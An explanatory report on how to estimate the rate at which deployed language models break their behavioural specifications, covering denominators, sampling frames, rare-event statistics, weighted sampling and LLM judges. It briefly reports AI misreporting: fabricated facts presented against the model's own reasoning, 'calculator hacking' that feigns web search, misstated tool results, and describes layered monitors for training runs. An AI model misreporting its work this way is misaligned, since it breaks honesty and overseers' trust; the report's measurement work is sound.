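# Estimating how often a deployed language model breaks its behavioural rules, from real user conversations

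## What a violation rate is a rate of

A violation rate is the share of a language model's responses, or of its conversations, that break a written rule about how the model should behave. A deployed model is one the public can use, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and its live traffic is the conversations real users have with it. To estimate a violation rate, someone draws a sample of that traffic, labels each sampled response as acceptable or not, and divides one count by another. The choice of numerator and denominator can change the result many times over, and two published rates with similar names may differ in both.

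A conversation is a list of messages, each with a role. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, distinguishes the user, the assistant (the model), the business that built an application on the model, OpenAI itself, and tools such as a web browser, whose output enters the conversation as text. A turn is one party's contribution. Violation rates per turn normally count assistant turns, since only the model can break its own rules.

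The Model Spec is one example of a specification. Its rules range from prohibitions that no user can lift, such as the one on helping to create biological weapons, to defaults that a user can lift implicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that Anthropic trains its models using a "constitution" of behavioural principles. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers who publish such a document should also report how far their models adhere to it.

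OpenAI does not claim that its models follow the Model Spec perfectly. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists reasons why they don't: training can lag behind a revision of the rules, can inadvertently teach behaviour that contradicts them, and can never cover the many rare situations that appear only at scale. OpenAI also writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a deployed model will sometimes break rules that were added too late for its training. A violation rate above zero is therefore expected, and the open question is how large it is.

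### Why test prompts give no rate of failure in use

Developers mostly measure adherence with a fixed test set of prompts that they choose before release and reuse to compare models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test set of 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. The model under test answers each prompt. A second model, the judge, receives the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case, and scores the answer from 1 to 7. An answer passes if the median of five such scores is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed on 72% of prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

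GPT-5.4 Thinking's 13% violation rate on the test does not measure how much of what it writes to users breaks the rules, because the test spreads its prompts across the clauses of a document without matching how often each clause comes up in real use. A clause that matters in one conversation in a million can have as many prompts as one that matters in one in ten. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they are not weighted by importance or real-world use.

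Other test sets deliberately favour hard cases, which makes them even less like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares rates in live traffic with OpenAI's results on "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations in which a model had already responded badly. GPT-5.4 Thinking produced disallowed harassment on 21% of the challenging prompts, but in only 63.4 of every 100,000 assistant turns in live traffic, or about 0.06%. No constant factor converts one rate into the other, because the same model never failed on the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing but broke that rule 11.4 times per 100,000 turns in live traffic. A better judge would not close this gap, because a set of chosen prompts doesn't show how often each situation comes up.

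Estimates from live traffic also depend on judges, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of conversations by hand. A judge's sensitivity is the share of true violations it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable responses it flags. When violations are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flags are wrong. Suppose one response in 10,000 breaks a rule, and the judge flags one acceptable response in 1,000. Even if it catches every true violation, about ten of every eleven flags will be false alarms.

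Random sampling adds further error, which analysts express as a confidence interval. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. If a judge flags 26 responses in a sample of 700,000, the estimate is 3.7 per 100,000 and the 95% interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.4. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so if the judge consistently flags too many or too few responses, the interval will be narrow but around the wrong rate.

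### The numerator: whose rule is broken

A response can go against the wishes of the company that wrote the specification, the operator (the business that built a product on the model), or the user. OpenAI's Model Spec partly merges their wishes into one standard through a "chain of command". Every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails in a conflict. Below the fixed rules, OpenAI leaves most decisions to the operator and then to the user, so an operator's legitimate instruction becomes part of the standard for that conversation.

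In one of Guo and Wolfe's test prompts, for example, an operator has instructed the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic haikus to choose from. Replying with one haiku is compliant, so it is not a violation, even though the user has reason to be annoyed. The user's wish matters only where the specification gives it weight, which it often but not always does.

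A flattering response that breaks the rule against sycophancy belongs in the numerator of the violation rate even if the user enjoyed it. In one of the Model Spec's worked examples, a user asks for an opinion on a "haiku" about fries in a hotel room that ignores the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. OpenAI labels an answer that offers only warm praise a violation because it never mentions the pattern. The user may well have liked that answer better, but the rule is a default that users can switch off only by an explicit instruction, and being pleased with a compliment is not an instruction.

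A refusal that angers the user may follow the rules or break them. The rules require the model to refuse to help make a bomb, but refusing to write an essay arguing that Stalin was a good leader is a violation, because under the Model Spec the model should argue for positions across the spectrum of opinion on request. Both users may send the same angry reply, so a count of angry replies would mix correct refusals with violations and would not give a violation rate under any specification.

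An invented source that nobody notices produces no complaint, so an analyst can find it only by checking the response. Whether it counts as a violation then depends on what the user asked for and how the analyst defines the category. OpenAI's examples treat made-up government statistics as compliant when the user wants them for a satirical article. Williams and colleagues found "fabricated facts" in 322.3 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 assistant turns, the highest rate of their 20 categories. Their definition is narrower than what most readers would call making things up. It covers information that the model presents as true although its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, indicates otherwise. A false citation with no such sign in the reasoning falls outside that category. It may count as concealed uncertainty, or as a misstated tool result if the model claimed to have searched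 for it, or it may not count towards any of the tracked rates.

### Where the line falls, and when it moves

Once the rule is settled, analysts still have to decide how bad a response must be to count as a violation. Some of the Model Spec's examples carry an intermediate grade, "minor issues", between compliant and violation. On a hard competition mathematics problem, a confident wrong solution is a violation, while a flawed solution in which the doubtful step is flagged as doubtful has minor issues. Analysts are free to count the middle grade as a violation or not, and the choice can change the rate a lot. If 20 of 1,000 responses score between 1 and 3 on Guo and Wolfe's scale, 80 score 4 or 5, and the rest score 6 or 7, the violation rate is 10% under their cut-off. Counting only scores of 3 and below would give 2%.

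OpenAI's publications use both strict and lenient thresholds. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts responses that "do not fully comply" with the desired behaviour, which includes answers that are merely not good enough. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), mainly reports whether a response was free of disallowed content, so a clumsy but harmless answer passes. Experts do not always agree on how to classify a response. Clinicians who rated answers to users in distress as desirable or undesirable for the 2025 publication agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time.

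The rules a model is judged against change over time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The October 2025 revision added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, which discourages language that could feed isolation or emotional reliance on the model. A reply containing such language a month earlier might have broken no rule that a judge could cite. The December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, so the same response can now be acceptable for an adult but a violation for a minor. A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the specification was used, because a revision can raise the rate even if the model hasn't changed.

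### The denominator: turns, conversations, users, views

A violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of things that could have been violations, which can be counted in several units. Dividing by assistant turns gives the chance that a given response breaks a rule. Dividing by conversations suits rules that a model can break gradually, such as those on emotional dependence, even if no single message is objectionable. Dividing by users, normally over a week, gives the share of users affected. The unit can also be smaller than a response. For factual errors, the August 2026 system card reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. A response with one error in twenty claims has a 5% error rate on the first measure but counts as a full failure on the second.

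Rates per user are higher than rates per turn because a user counts if even one of their turns contains a violation. If each turn has probability *p* of a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 322.3 fabricated facts per 100,000 turns, someone who receives 50 responses in a week would have about a 15% chance of seeing at least one. The independence assumption is surely too simple. Violations probably cluster in certain topics and certain people's conversations, in which case fewer users see any and some see a great many. The rate per turn can be the same either way, so converting it into a rate per user requires data on which users received the violations.

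The turn works less well as a unit for long automated tasks. When a model works as a coding agent, a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, as Williams and colleagues point out, and any of them might delete a file or leak a password. Counting all those calls as one turn, the same as a reply that gives a recipe, understates the opportunities for failure.

The remaining candidate, exposure, comes from social media platforms, which faced the same choice earlier. Counting posts served them badly because one post may have no viewers and another may have millions. Meta popularised a view-based measure called *prevalence*, and YouTube adopted a similar one, the *violative view rate*. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines Pinterest's version as the fraction of all views on a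 given day that went to content violating a given policy. This is the sum of *C*·*Y* over all items divided by the sum of *C*, where *C* is an item's number of views and *Y* is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. For example, if two posts in 1,000 break a rule, the rate by posts is 0.2%. If nobody views either post, prevalence is zero, but if one of them draws 50,000 of the day's million views, prevalence is at least 5%.

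The distinction between counting turns and counting views matters less for chatbots, since a response usually has a single reader. The two counts differ when a filter outside the model blocks a response before the user sees it. The Model Spec covers the model, not the rest of the product, and OpenAI runs its disallowed-content tests without the surrounding safeguards. A blocked violation should count towards a rate meant to describe the model, but not one meant to describe what users experience.

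### What users say and what the model does

Content platforms also had only users' posts to classify. A chatbot conversation contains both the user's words and the model's, and a "prevalence" could refer to either. The best-known figures of this kind, which OpenAI published in October 2025, refer to the user's words.

| Signs in users' conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users |
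|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The last column multiplies OpenAI's percentages by the number of weekly users its chief executive had recently given, which Raicu reports in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs, so adding them would count some people more than once. In the first row, the user figure covers explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure has a broader definition that covers explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The factor of three between them therefore doesn't only reflect the difference between counting users and counting messages. OpenAI calls all of these figures initial estimates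 that may change materially as its methods and users change.

None of these figures is a violation rate. A person who writes about suicide has broken no rule of the Model Spec, and the model may have answered every one of those messages well. What the table gives is the frequency of a situation in which a bad answer would be especially serious. To reach a violation rate one needs a further quantity, the share of those situations in which the model fails:

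overall violation rate = how often the situation arises × how often the model fails when it does

The last term is a conditional rate, which counts failures only among the messages where the situation arises. Suppose that signs of suicidal thinking appear in 0.05% of messages, or 50 per 100,000, and that the model answers 4% of those badly (an invented figure). The overall rate is then 2 bad answers per 100,000 messages. Now suppose that a new version halves the failure rate to 2%, but the product becomes popular with people in distress and the situation arises twice as often. The overall rate is still 2 per 100,000, even though a message showing these signs is now half as likely to get a bad answer. The conditional rate is therefore the one needed to judge the model, while the overall rate is needed to judge the harm.

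OpenAI's automated test of difficult self-harm conversations cannot supply the missing term, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their high likelihood of producing a bad response. The new GPT-5 model complied 91% of the time on that test, but taking 9% of 50 to get 4.5 bad answers per 100,000 messages would not give a meaningful estimate. OpenAI also measured behaviour in live traffic, but published only the relative improvement, a fall of 65% to 80% in responses short of the standard. Without the level from which they fell, nobody outside the company can do the multiplication.

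The sound procedure is to estimate both terms from one sample, labelling each turn once for the situation and once for the response. Errors in the first label then distort the conditional rate. The rate comes out too low if the classifier misses veiled hints of suicidal thinking and the model handles those cases worst, or if the classifier includes harmless conversations, which the model handles easily. The sample also has to be very large. In 100,000 turns drawn at random, a situation that occurs in 0.05% of turns will appear about 50 times, and a model that fails in 4% of those cases will fail about twice.

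## Choosing which conversations to examine

An analyst can label only a small part of live traffic, so the estimated violation rate depends on which conversations could enter the sample and how likely each one was to be chosen. The sampling frame is the part of live traffic the analyst can draw from. A larger sample gives a more precise rate for conversations inside the frame but no information about those outside it.

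### What the sampling frame leaves out

Williams and colleagues drew about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, between 12 and 26 March 2026, and about 200,000 from each of the three earlier models. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, and conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which businesses build on the model) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process.

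The effect of such gaps follows from a weighted average:

true rate = share inside the frame × rate inside + share outside × rate outside

If 30% of turns lie outside the sampling frame and break a rule three times as often as the rest, the true rate is 0.7 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 times the measured one. That factor is the same whether the sample has 7,000 conversations or 700,000. The directions in the table below are inferences from how people tend to use each product, not measurements.

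| Left out | Likely error in the measured rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users who opted out | Unclear | They may bring more sensitive requests, or more confidential but harmless office work |
| Temporary chats | Too low for sexual content, self-harm and wrongdoing | People may prefer a chat that leaves no history for matters they want to hide |
| Employees | Slightly too low, if anything | Staff may provoke failures on purpose |
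| Enterprise | Too high for disallowed content, perhaps too low for misreported work | Office tasks seldom involve sex or violence but often have results that a model can misreport |
| API | Unclear | Uses range from sorting invoices to companion apps |
| Codex | Too low for false claims about tools and finished work | Long tasks with many tool calls give more occasions for them |
| File attachments | Too low for invented or misstated content | The model can misreport what a file contains |

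Whether an exclusion is a fault depends on what the rate is meant to describe. Leaving out employees is sensible if the aim is to describe the public's experience. Leaving out Codex matters little for a claim about ChatGPT, but a lot for a claim about "GPT-5.4". Williams and colleagues say their rates are most representative of the conversations left after filtering. They studied coding agents separately, using about 120,000 Codex sessions of OpenAI employees, and included only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. Findings from employees' sessions can't be applied to customers' sessions without further evidence that the two are alike.

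The sampling frame for GPT-5.4 also covered only conversations from 7 to 21 days after release, so it missed the first week, when curious users may be most inclined to test a new model's limits.

Within the frame, Williams and colleagues gave every eligible user turn the same chance of selection. A conversation with 50 user turns therefore had 50 times the chance of one with a single turn, which is correct for estimating a rate per turn. An analyst who picks conversations with equal probability and takes one turn from each will over-represent turns from short conversations. To recover the rate per turn, the analyst has to weight each label by the number of turns in its conversation. This weighting matters if models behave worse late in long conversations.

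### The arithmetic of rare events

If each of *N* sampled responses has the same probability *p* of being a violation, independently of the others, the number of violations *K* follows a binomial distribution:

P(*K* = *k*) = [*N*! / (*k*!(*N* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*)

On average *K* equals *Np*, and its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is √(*Np*(1 − *p*)), which is close to √(*Np*) when *p* is small. Dividing by *Np* gives the relative standard error, the typical error as a fraction of the rate, which is about 1/√(*Np*). Precision therefore depends on how many violations the sample contains. One hundred violations give a relative standard error of 10%, whether the sample has 10,000 responses or ten million. At the rates Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, a sample of 700,000 turns contains about 2,256 fabricated facts but only about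 26 self-harm violations, so the relative standard errors are about 2% and 20%.

The textbook 95% interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down when *K* is small. With 3 violations in 100,000 responses, it runs from −0.4 to 6.4 per 100,000, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates would make the observed share unsurprising, with the standard error recalculated for each of them. With *z* = 1.96, its ends are

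[*K* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*K*(1 − *K*/*N*) + *z*²/4)] / (*N* + *z*²)

For the same 3 violations, this gives 1.0 to 8.8 per 100,000. The interval rightly extends further above 3 than below it, because a true rate of 8 could plausibly produce only 3 cases by chance, while a rate far below 1 would be very unlikely to produce that many.

If a sample contains no violations, the textbook confidence interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model never fails. A better upper bound comes from the probability of seeing no violations in *N* responses, (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the true violation rate. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, a result known as the rule of three. Finding no violations in 100,000 responses is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 3 per 100,000, but a service that produces a billion responses could still have nearly 30,000 violations.

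Zero counts also cause difficulty when analysts compare two rates by dividing one by the other, because the ratio is then either zero or undefined. Williams and colleagues replace *K*/*N* with (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), known as Jeffreys smoothing. The smoothed rate is a Bayesian estimate, the average of the plausible rates given the data and a standard prior that favours no rate strongly. The correction is negligible for common violations, but for absent ones the result depends entirely on the sample size. Zero cases in 200,000 responses become 0.25 per 100,000, and zero cases in 700,000 become 0.07. These smoothed rates differ by a factor of 3.5 although neither sample contained a violation, so a large ratio between two very rare categories deserves suspicion.

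### How common an unknown violation could be

Analysts can count only violations that someone has defined. To look for new kinds, Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit over GPT-5.4's live traffic, after calculating how frequent a new kind would have to be for the audit to find it. For this calculation, they required a kind to occur at least 10 times in the sample, assumed that no more than 10 new kinds existed, and accepted a 5% total chance of missing any kind at or above the minimum frequency.

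The chance that at least one of ten things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so each type may have a 0.5% chance of being too scarce in the sample. The threshold *θ* is the lowest rate that satisfies

P(Binomial(*N*, *θ*) < 10) ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005

For rare events, this probability depends almost entirely on the expected count, *Nθ*. It drops to 0.5% when the expected count reaches 20, twice the number the audit requires. With *N* at about 700,000, the threshold rate is 20/700,000, or one turn in 35,000 (0.00286%).

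The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic. Concluding that none exists above 0.00286% also assumes that the audit has perfect recall at 10 occurrences, meaning that it always notices a type that appears 10 times. This is a strong assumption, because the ten cases may be scattered among 700,000 conversations on unrelated subjects, and the audit has to recognise them as instances of the same fault. There is little evidence for it. A retrospective audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is one example of a fairly common behaviour. If the audit needed 30 occurrences to notice a type, the expected count would have to be about 46 and the threshold would rise to 0.0066%.

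The threshold also applies to each type separately, so ten unknown types just below it could together affect almost 0.03% of turns, more than the measured rate of most known categories of disallowed content.

### Giving suspicious conversations a higher chance

Uniform sampling spends almost every label on an acceptable response. Pinterest's system, which measures the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts, instead draws suspicious posts more often and then corrects for having done so. Dobi and colleagues give each post a weight

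*w* = *C*^*ν* × (*s*^*γ* + *ε*)

where *C* is its number of views and *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents *ν* and *γ* set how strongly views and risk affect the choice, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. A post's draw probability *p* is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The small constant *ε* keeps every post selectable, however harmless it looks, and posts without a score receive a stand-in such as the day's median.

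A sample drawn this way contains far too many violations, so the analyst divides each label by its draw probability. If *Y* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator of prevalence is

Σ(*C* × *Y* / *p*) / Σ(*C* / *p*)

with both sums running over the sampled posts. In a rate per chatbot turn, *C* is 1 for every turn. A turn with ten times the usual chance of selection then counts a tenth as much. The score affects only which posts get a label, never what the label is, and so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without pushing it up or down. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation by degrading the scores severely. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, while the 95% interval became 63% wider.

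In a year of daily runs on three policies, this method found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. A simulation with 300,000 artificial posts, about 0.5% of them violations, shows how much this can improve precision. With 10,000 labels, raising *γ* from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval 46% narrower. Raising *γ* to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At *γ* = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at *γ* = 1.

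The reversal comes from very unequal weights. With *γ* at 4, a post with a score of 0.9 is over 6,000 times as likely to be drawn as an equally popular post with a score of 0.1. The low-scoring post rarely enters the sample, but when it does, it counts over 6,000 times as much, so a handful of such posts dominates the estimate. To monitor this problem, Pinterest's dashboards track the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. They approximate it with the statistician Leslie Kish's formula, (Σ*a*)²/Σ*a*², where *a* = *C*/*p* is the weight of one label. A hundred labels with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100, but if one label has 100 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size is about 4.

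Kish's formula can mislead when violations are rare, because it ignores which labels have the large weights. At *γ* = 1 in the simulation, it gives an effective sample size of 4,300 out of 10,000, which suggests a loss of precision. Yet sampling by views alone would have needed about 34,000 labels to produce an interval as narrow. Violations tended to have high scores, and hence small weights, so no single violation could move the estimate far. Dobi and colleagues therefore track the number of violations alongside the effective sample size, and recommend the smallest exponent that yields enough violations.

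A chatbot developer could do the same with scores from its own classifiers. OpenAI describes a tool called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find valuable data for safety evaluation. A developer can estimate a violation rate from conversations found this way only if it knows the probability that each one entered the sample.

### A worked example with two groups

Stratified sampling is a simpler version of the same idea. The analyst divides the traffic into groups, samples each at its own rate, and weights the results by the groups' true sizes. Suppose the analyst has 1,000,000 conversations and can label 10,000 of them. A score flags 1% of the conversations. Of the 10,000 flagged conversations, 5% (500) contain a violation, and of the other 990,000, 0.01% (99) do. In total, 599 conversations contain a violation, so the true rate is about 0.06%.

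With *W* for a group's share of the traffic, *p* for its violation rate and *n* for its number of labels, the variance of the combined estimate (the square of its standard error) is the sum over both groups of

*W*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

| Labels on flagged / unflagged conversations | Violations expected in the sample | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample, about 100 / 9,900 | 5 + 1 | 41% |
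| 5,000 / 5,000 | 250 + 0.5 | 24% |
| 2,000 / 8,000 | 100 + 0.8 | 20% |

A uniform sample would need about 41,000 labels to match the 20% in the last row. The even split finds more than twice as many violations as the 2,000/8,000 split, but its estimate is less precise. The extra violations come from the flagged group, where 2,000 labels are already enough to estimate the rate well. The unflagged conversations contribute 95% of the variance under the even split and 84% under the 2,000/8,000 split. Moving more labels to them does not help, because the 2,000/8,000 split is already close to the best one.

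The 20% figure also makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. With 8,000 labels on unflagged conversations, there is a 45% chance of finding no violations among them. The estimate then rests on the flagged group alone and is about 17% too low on average. If one violation is found, it counts as 124, which is more than the 99 violations the unflagged group actually contains. The judge's false alarms in this group can distort the estimate even more, because they may far outnumber the true violations.

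Violations are easier to find in flagged conversations, but labelling only those would put the rate at 0.05%, with no sign that the estimate missed another 99 per million. The omission could be much worse for a new kind of violation that the score was not designed to detect, because most cases would then be unflagged. A better score would flag more violations, but measuring how many remain unflagged would still require labelling unflagged conversations.

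### Several turns from the same user

These formulas treat labels as independent, but turns from one user usually resemble one another because people return to the same topics and phrase their requests in the same way. The model's earlier answers in a conversation are also part of its input, so a response that breaks a rule may make the next one more likely to break it.

Correlation between turns from the same user does little harm when the analyst draws single turns at random from a service with hundreds of millions of users, since few people will contribute more than one. It matters when the analyst draws users, or whole conversations, and labels many turns from each. The variance of the estimate is then multiplied by the design effect, which is about 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*, where *b* is the number of turns per user and *ρ* is the correlation between two turns from the same user. With 10 turns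 from each of 10,000 users and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 100,000 labels give only as much precision as about 36,000 independent ones. Ignoring this makes the confidence interval too narrow. One remedy is to calculate the standard error from each user's totals instead of from single turns.

Estimating the share of users affected by violations requires sampling by user. Dobi and colleagues sketch a two-stage design for the equivalent measure at Pinterest but leave its development to future work. The design first samples users, then some of the posts each user saw. An analyst who labels only some of a user's turns will miss any violations in the others, so the raw share of affected users will be too low.

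An interval estimated from past conversations is also a less reliable guide to future rates when a few users cause many of the violations. If fifty persistent people cause half of all violations of some rule, a random sample can measure this month's rate accurately, but next month's rate depends on whether those people come back.

### Events too rare to sample

A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues give this as an example of a failure their method would probably miss, and suggest deliberately skewing the sample to help catch it. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such probabilities, which differ in whether the failure is rare because the prompt is rare or because the model rarely chooses that answer.

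Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a model produce one particular token (a word or piece of a word). They used small models with one, two or four layers that always chose the most probable next token. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and establishing them took more than four billion samples for each combination of model and input type. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

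Wu and Hilton's more successful approach was importance sampling. It draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the target output is more common, then weights each input that produces the target by its original probability divided by its altered one, the same correction Pinterest makes. Their other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of the distribution's tail would produce the target. It was less accurate than importance sampling, but both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails if the search never finds an input that triggers the output.

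Both approaches assume a formally specified distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton had one because they built their inputs from independently drawn tokens. Nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will type a given message, so an analyst can reweight conversations already in the logs but can't correctly weight an invented one.

Harmful answers can also be rare because a model only occasionally gives one to a particular request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave several small models the same 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version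 of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely. They sampled from that version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The results matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

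The method requires a reliable judge of harm and access to the model's weights, which a developer has but most outsiders do not. The experiments also covered only fixed, single-turn prompts and models that do not reason before answering. The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model treats the same request from thousands of users, who will phrase it differently.

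In principle, a developer could estimate this probability for each prompt in a random sample of live traffic and average the results. That would remove the error from seeing only one answer per prompt, but not the error from sampling only some of the prompts. If almost all the risk comes from one conversation in 10 million, a sample of a million will probably miss it.

Researchers can use extrapolation to estimate risks beyond the prompts they sampled. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability *q*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and forecast the highest *q* among many more queries. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *q*). For a broad class of distributions, those with a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls almost linearly as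 the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it to estimate, for example, the score that only one query in 90,000 would exceed.

The method was tested on model-written requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions fell within a factor of ten of the true highest probability. Across all combinations of sizes and models in the main test, 72% did, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a violation rate, but a developer can still use such a forecast to judge whether a failure that never appeared in testing is likely to appear after release.

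These forecasts assume that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution and that the linear trend continues beyond the data. Fitting the line to only ten points also makes results vary from one test set to the next. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts under a shift in distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Williams and colleagues also point out that if a new ability creates failures that old conversations do not provoke, even a skewed and corrected sample of those conversations will miss them.

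*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of extreme behaviour in models whose weights are secret. The method turns random numbers into prompts through a fixed mapping, which provides the formal input distribution that live traffic lacks. It then works in stages, each time keeping the prompts with the most extreme responses, generating variations of them, and recording what fraction passes the next, stricter threshold. Multiplying the fractions gives the final probability, so four stages at 10% each make one in 10,000. As few as 200 model calls were enough to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. However, the estimates varied substantially with the mapping, and Eshra and colleagues present them as reference values for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the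 behaviour occurs in deployment.

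## Labelling conversations with classifiers and correcting for their errors

Classifiers label nearly all the responses in a sample of real user conversations, and their false alarms can outnumber the violations they find. Analysts therefore have people label a smaller set of responses, measure the classifier's error rates on that set, and use those rates to correct the count of flagged responses.

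### From a written rule to a frozen judge

A rule in a specification is usually too short to settle real cases, so the analyst expands it into a judge prompt that defines the violation, lists exceptions and asks for an answer in a fixed format. Dobi and colleagues describe a prompt of about 3,000 tokens at Pinterest, where policy experts review the text of the rule and the judge returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Williams and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each type of violation and used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as the judge. It labelled only the last assistant turn of each conversation. This suits a rate per turn because an earlier violation in the same conversation can't count again.

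A judge that reasons at length is expensive to run on every response. A developer can save money by putting a cheap screening model first and sending only the responses it picks out to the stronger judge. OpenAI monitors its training runs with layers of this kind, which according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* begin with probes of the model's internal activity and end with agents that investigate whole transcripts. In a two-stage pipeline, a violation gets a flag only if both models catch it, so their sensitivities multiply:

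combined sensitivity = share of violations the screen passes on × share of those the judge flags

If the screen forwards 80% of violations to the judge and the judge flags 90% of those, the pipeline finds 72% of violations. Even a perfect judge could not raise this above 80%. False positive rates also multiply, so the combined rate is lower than either alone. If the screen forwards 2% of acceptable responses and the judge wrongly flags 2.5% of those, the combined false positive rate is 0.05%.

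The judge's two figures have to be measured on responses that the screen passes on to it. Its error rate on ordinary traffic is a poor substitute, because an acceptable response that the screen wrongly flags is also more likely to be wrongly flagged by the judge. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of such responses instead of 2.5%, the combined false positive rate is 0.2%, four times as high. To avoid losing violations that a screen would miss, Pinterest uses risk scores only to set each post's chance of selection, so some low-scoring posts still reach the judge.

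The analyst then compares the judge's labels with a human-labelled reference set. Pinterest uses the majority of three human labels as the standard and launches a metric only if the judge stays within set tolerances. After launch, it sends a random subset of each day's sample to human reviewers and periodically renews the reference set. Human labels also contain errors. When Dobi and colleagues scored professional reviewers against policy experts, a majority of three reviewers found about 3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer, and wrongly flagged 1 to 2 points fewer of the acceptable posts.

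Finally, the analyst freezes the judge by fixing its model version, its settings, its prompt and the text of the rule. Williams and colleagues froze their judge prompts before making forecasts and ran the same prompts on live traffic after release. Freezing the judge keeps analysts from mistaking an improvement in the prompt for a change in the deployed model, though the judge can still be wrong.

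### Why false positives dominate when violations are rare

Let *θ* be the true violation rate per turn, *r* the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate. Violations make up a share *θ* of all turns, and the judge flags a share *r* of them. Acceptable responses make up the remaining 1 − *θ*, and the judge flags a share *f* of those. The measured rate is the sum:

measured rate = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

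Suppose *θ* and *f* are both 0.1% and *r* is 0.9. In a million turns, the judge then flags 900 of the 1,000 violations and 999 of the 999,000 acceptable responses. Slightly more than half of the flags are false, and the measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate. Even with perfect sensitivity, about half of the flags would be false.

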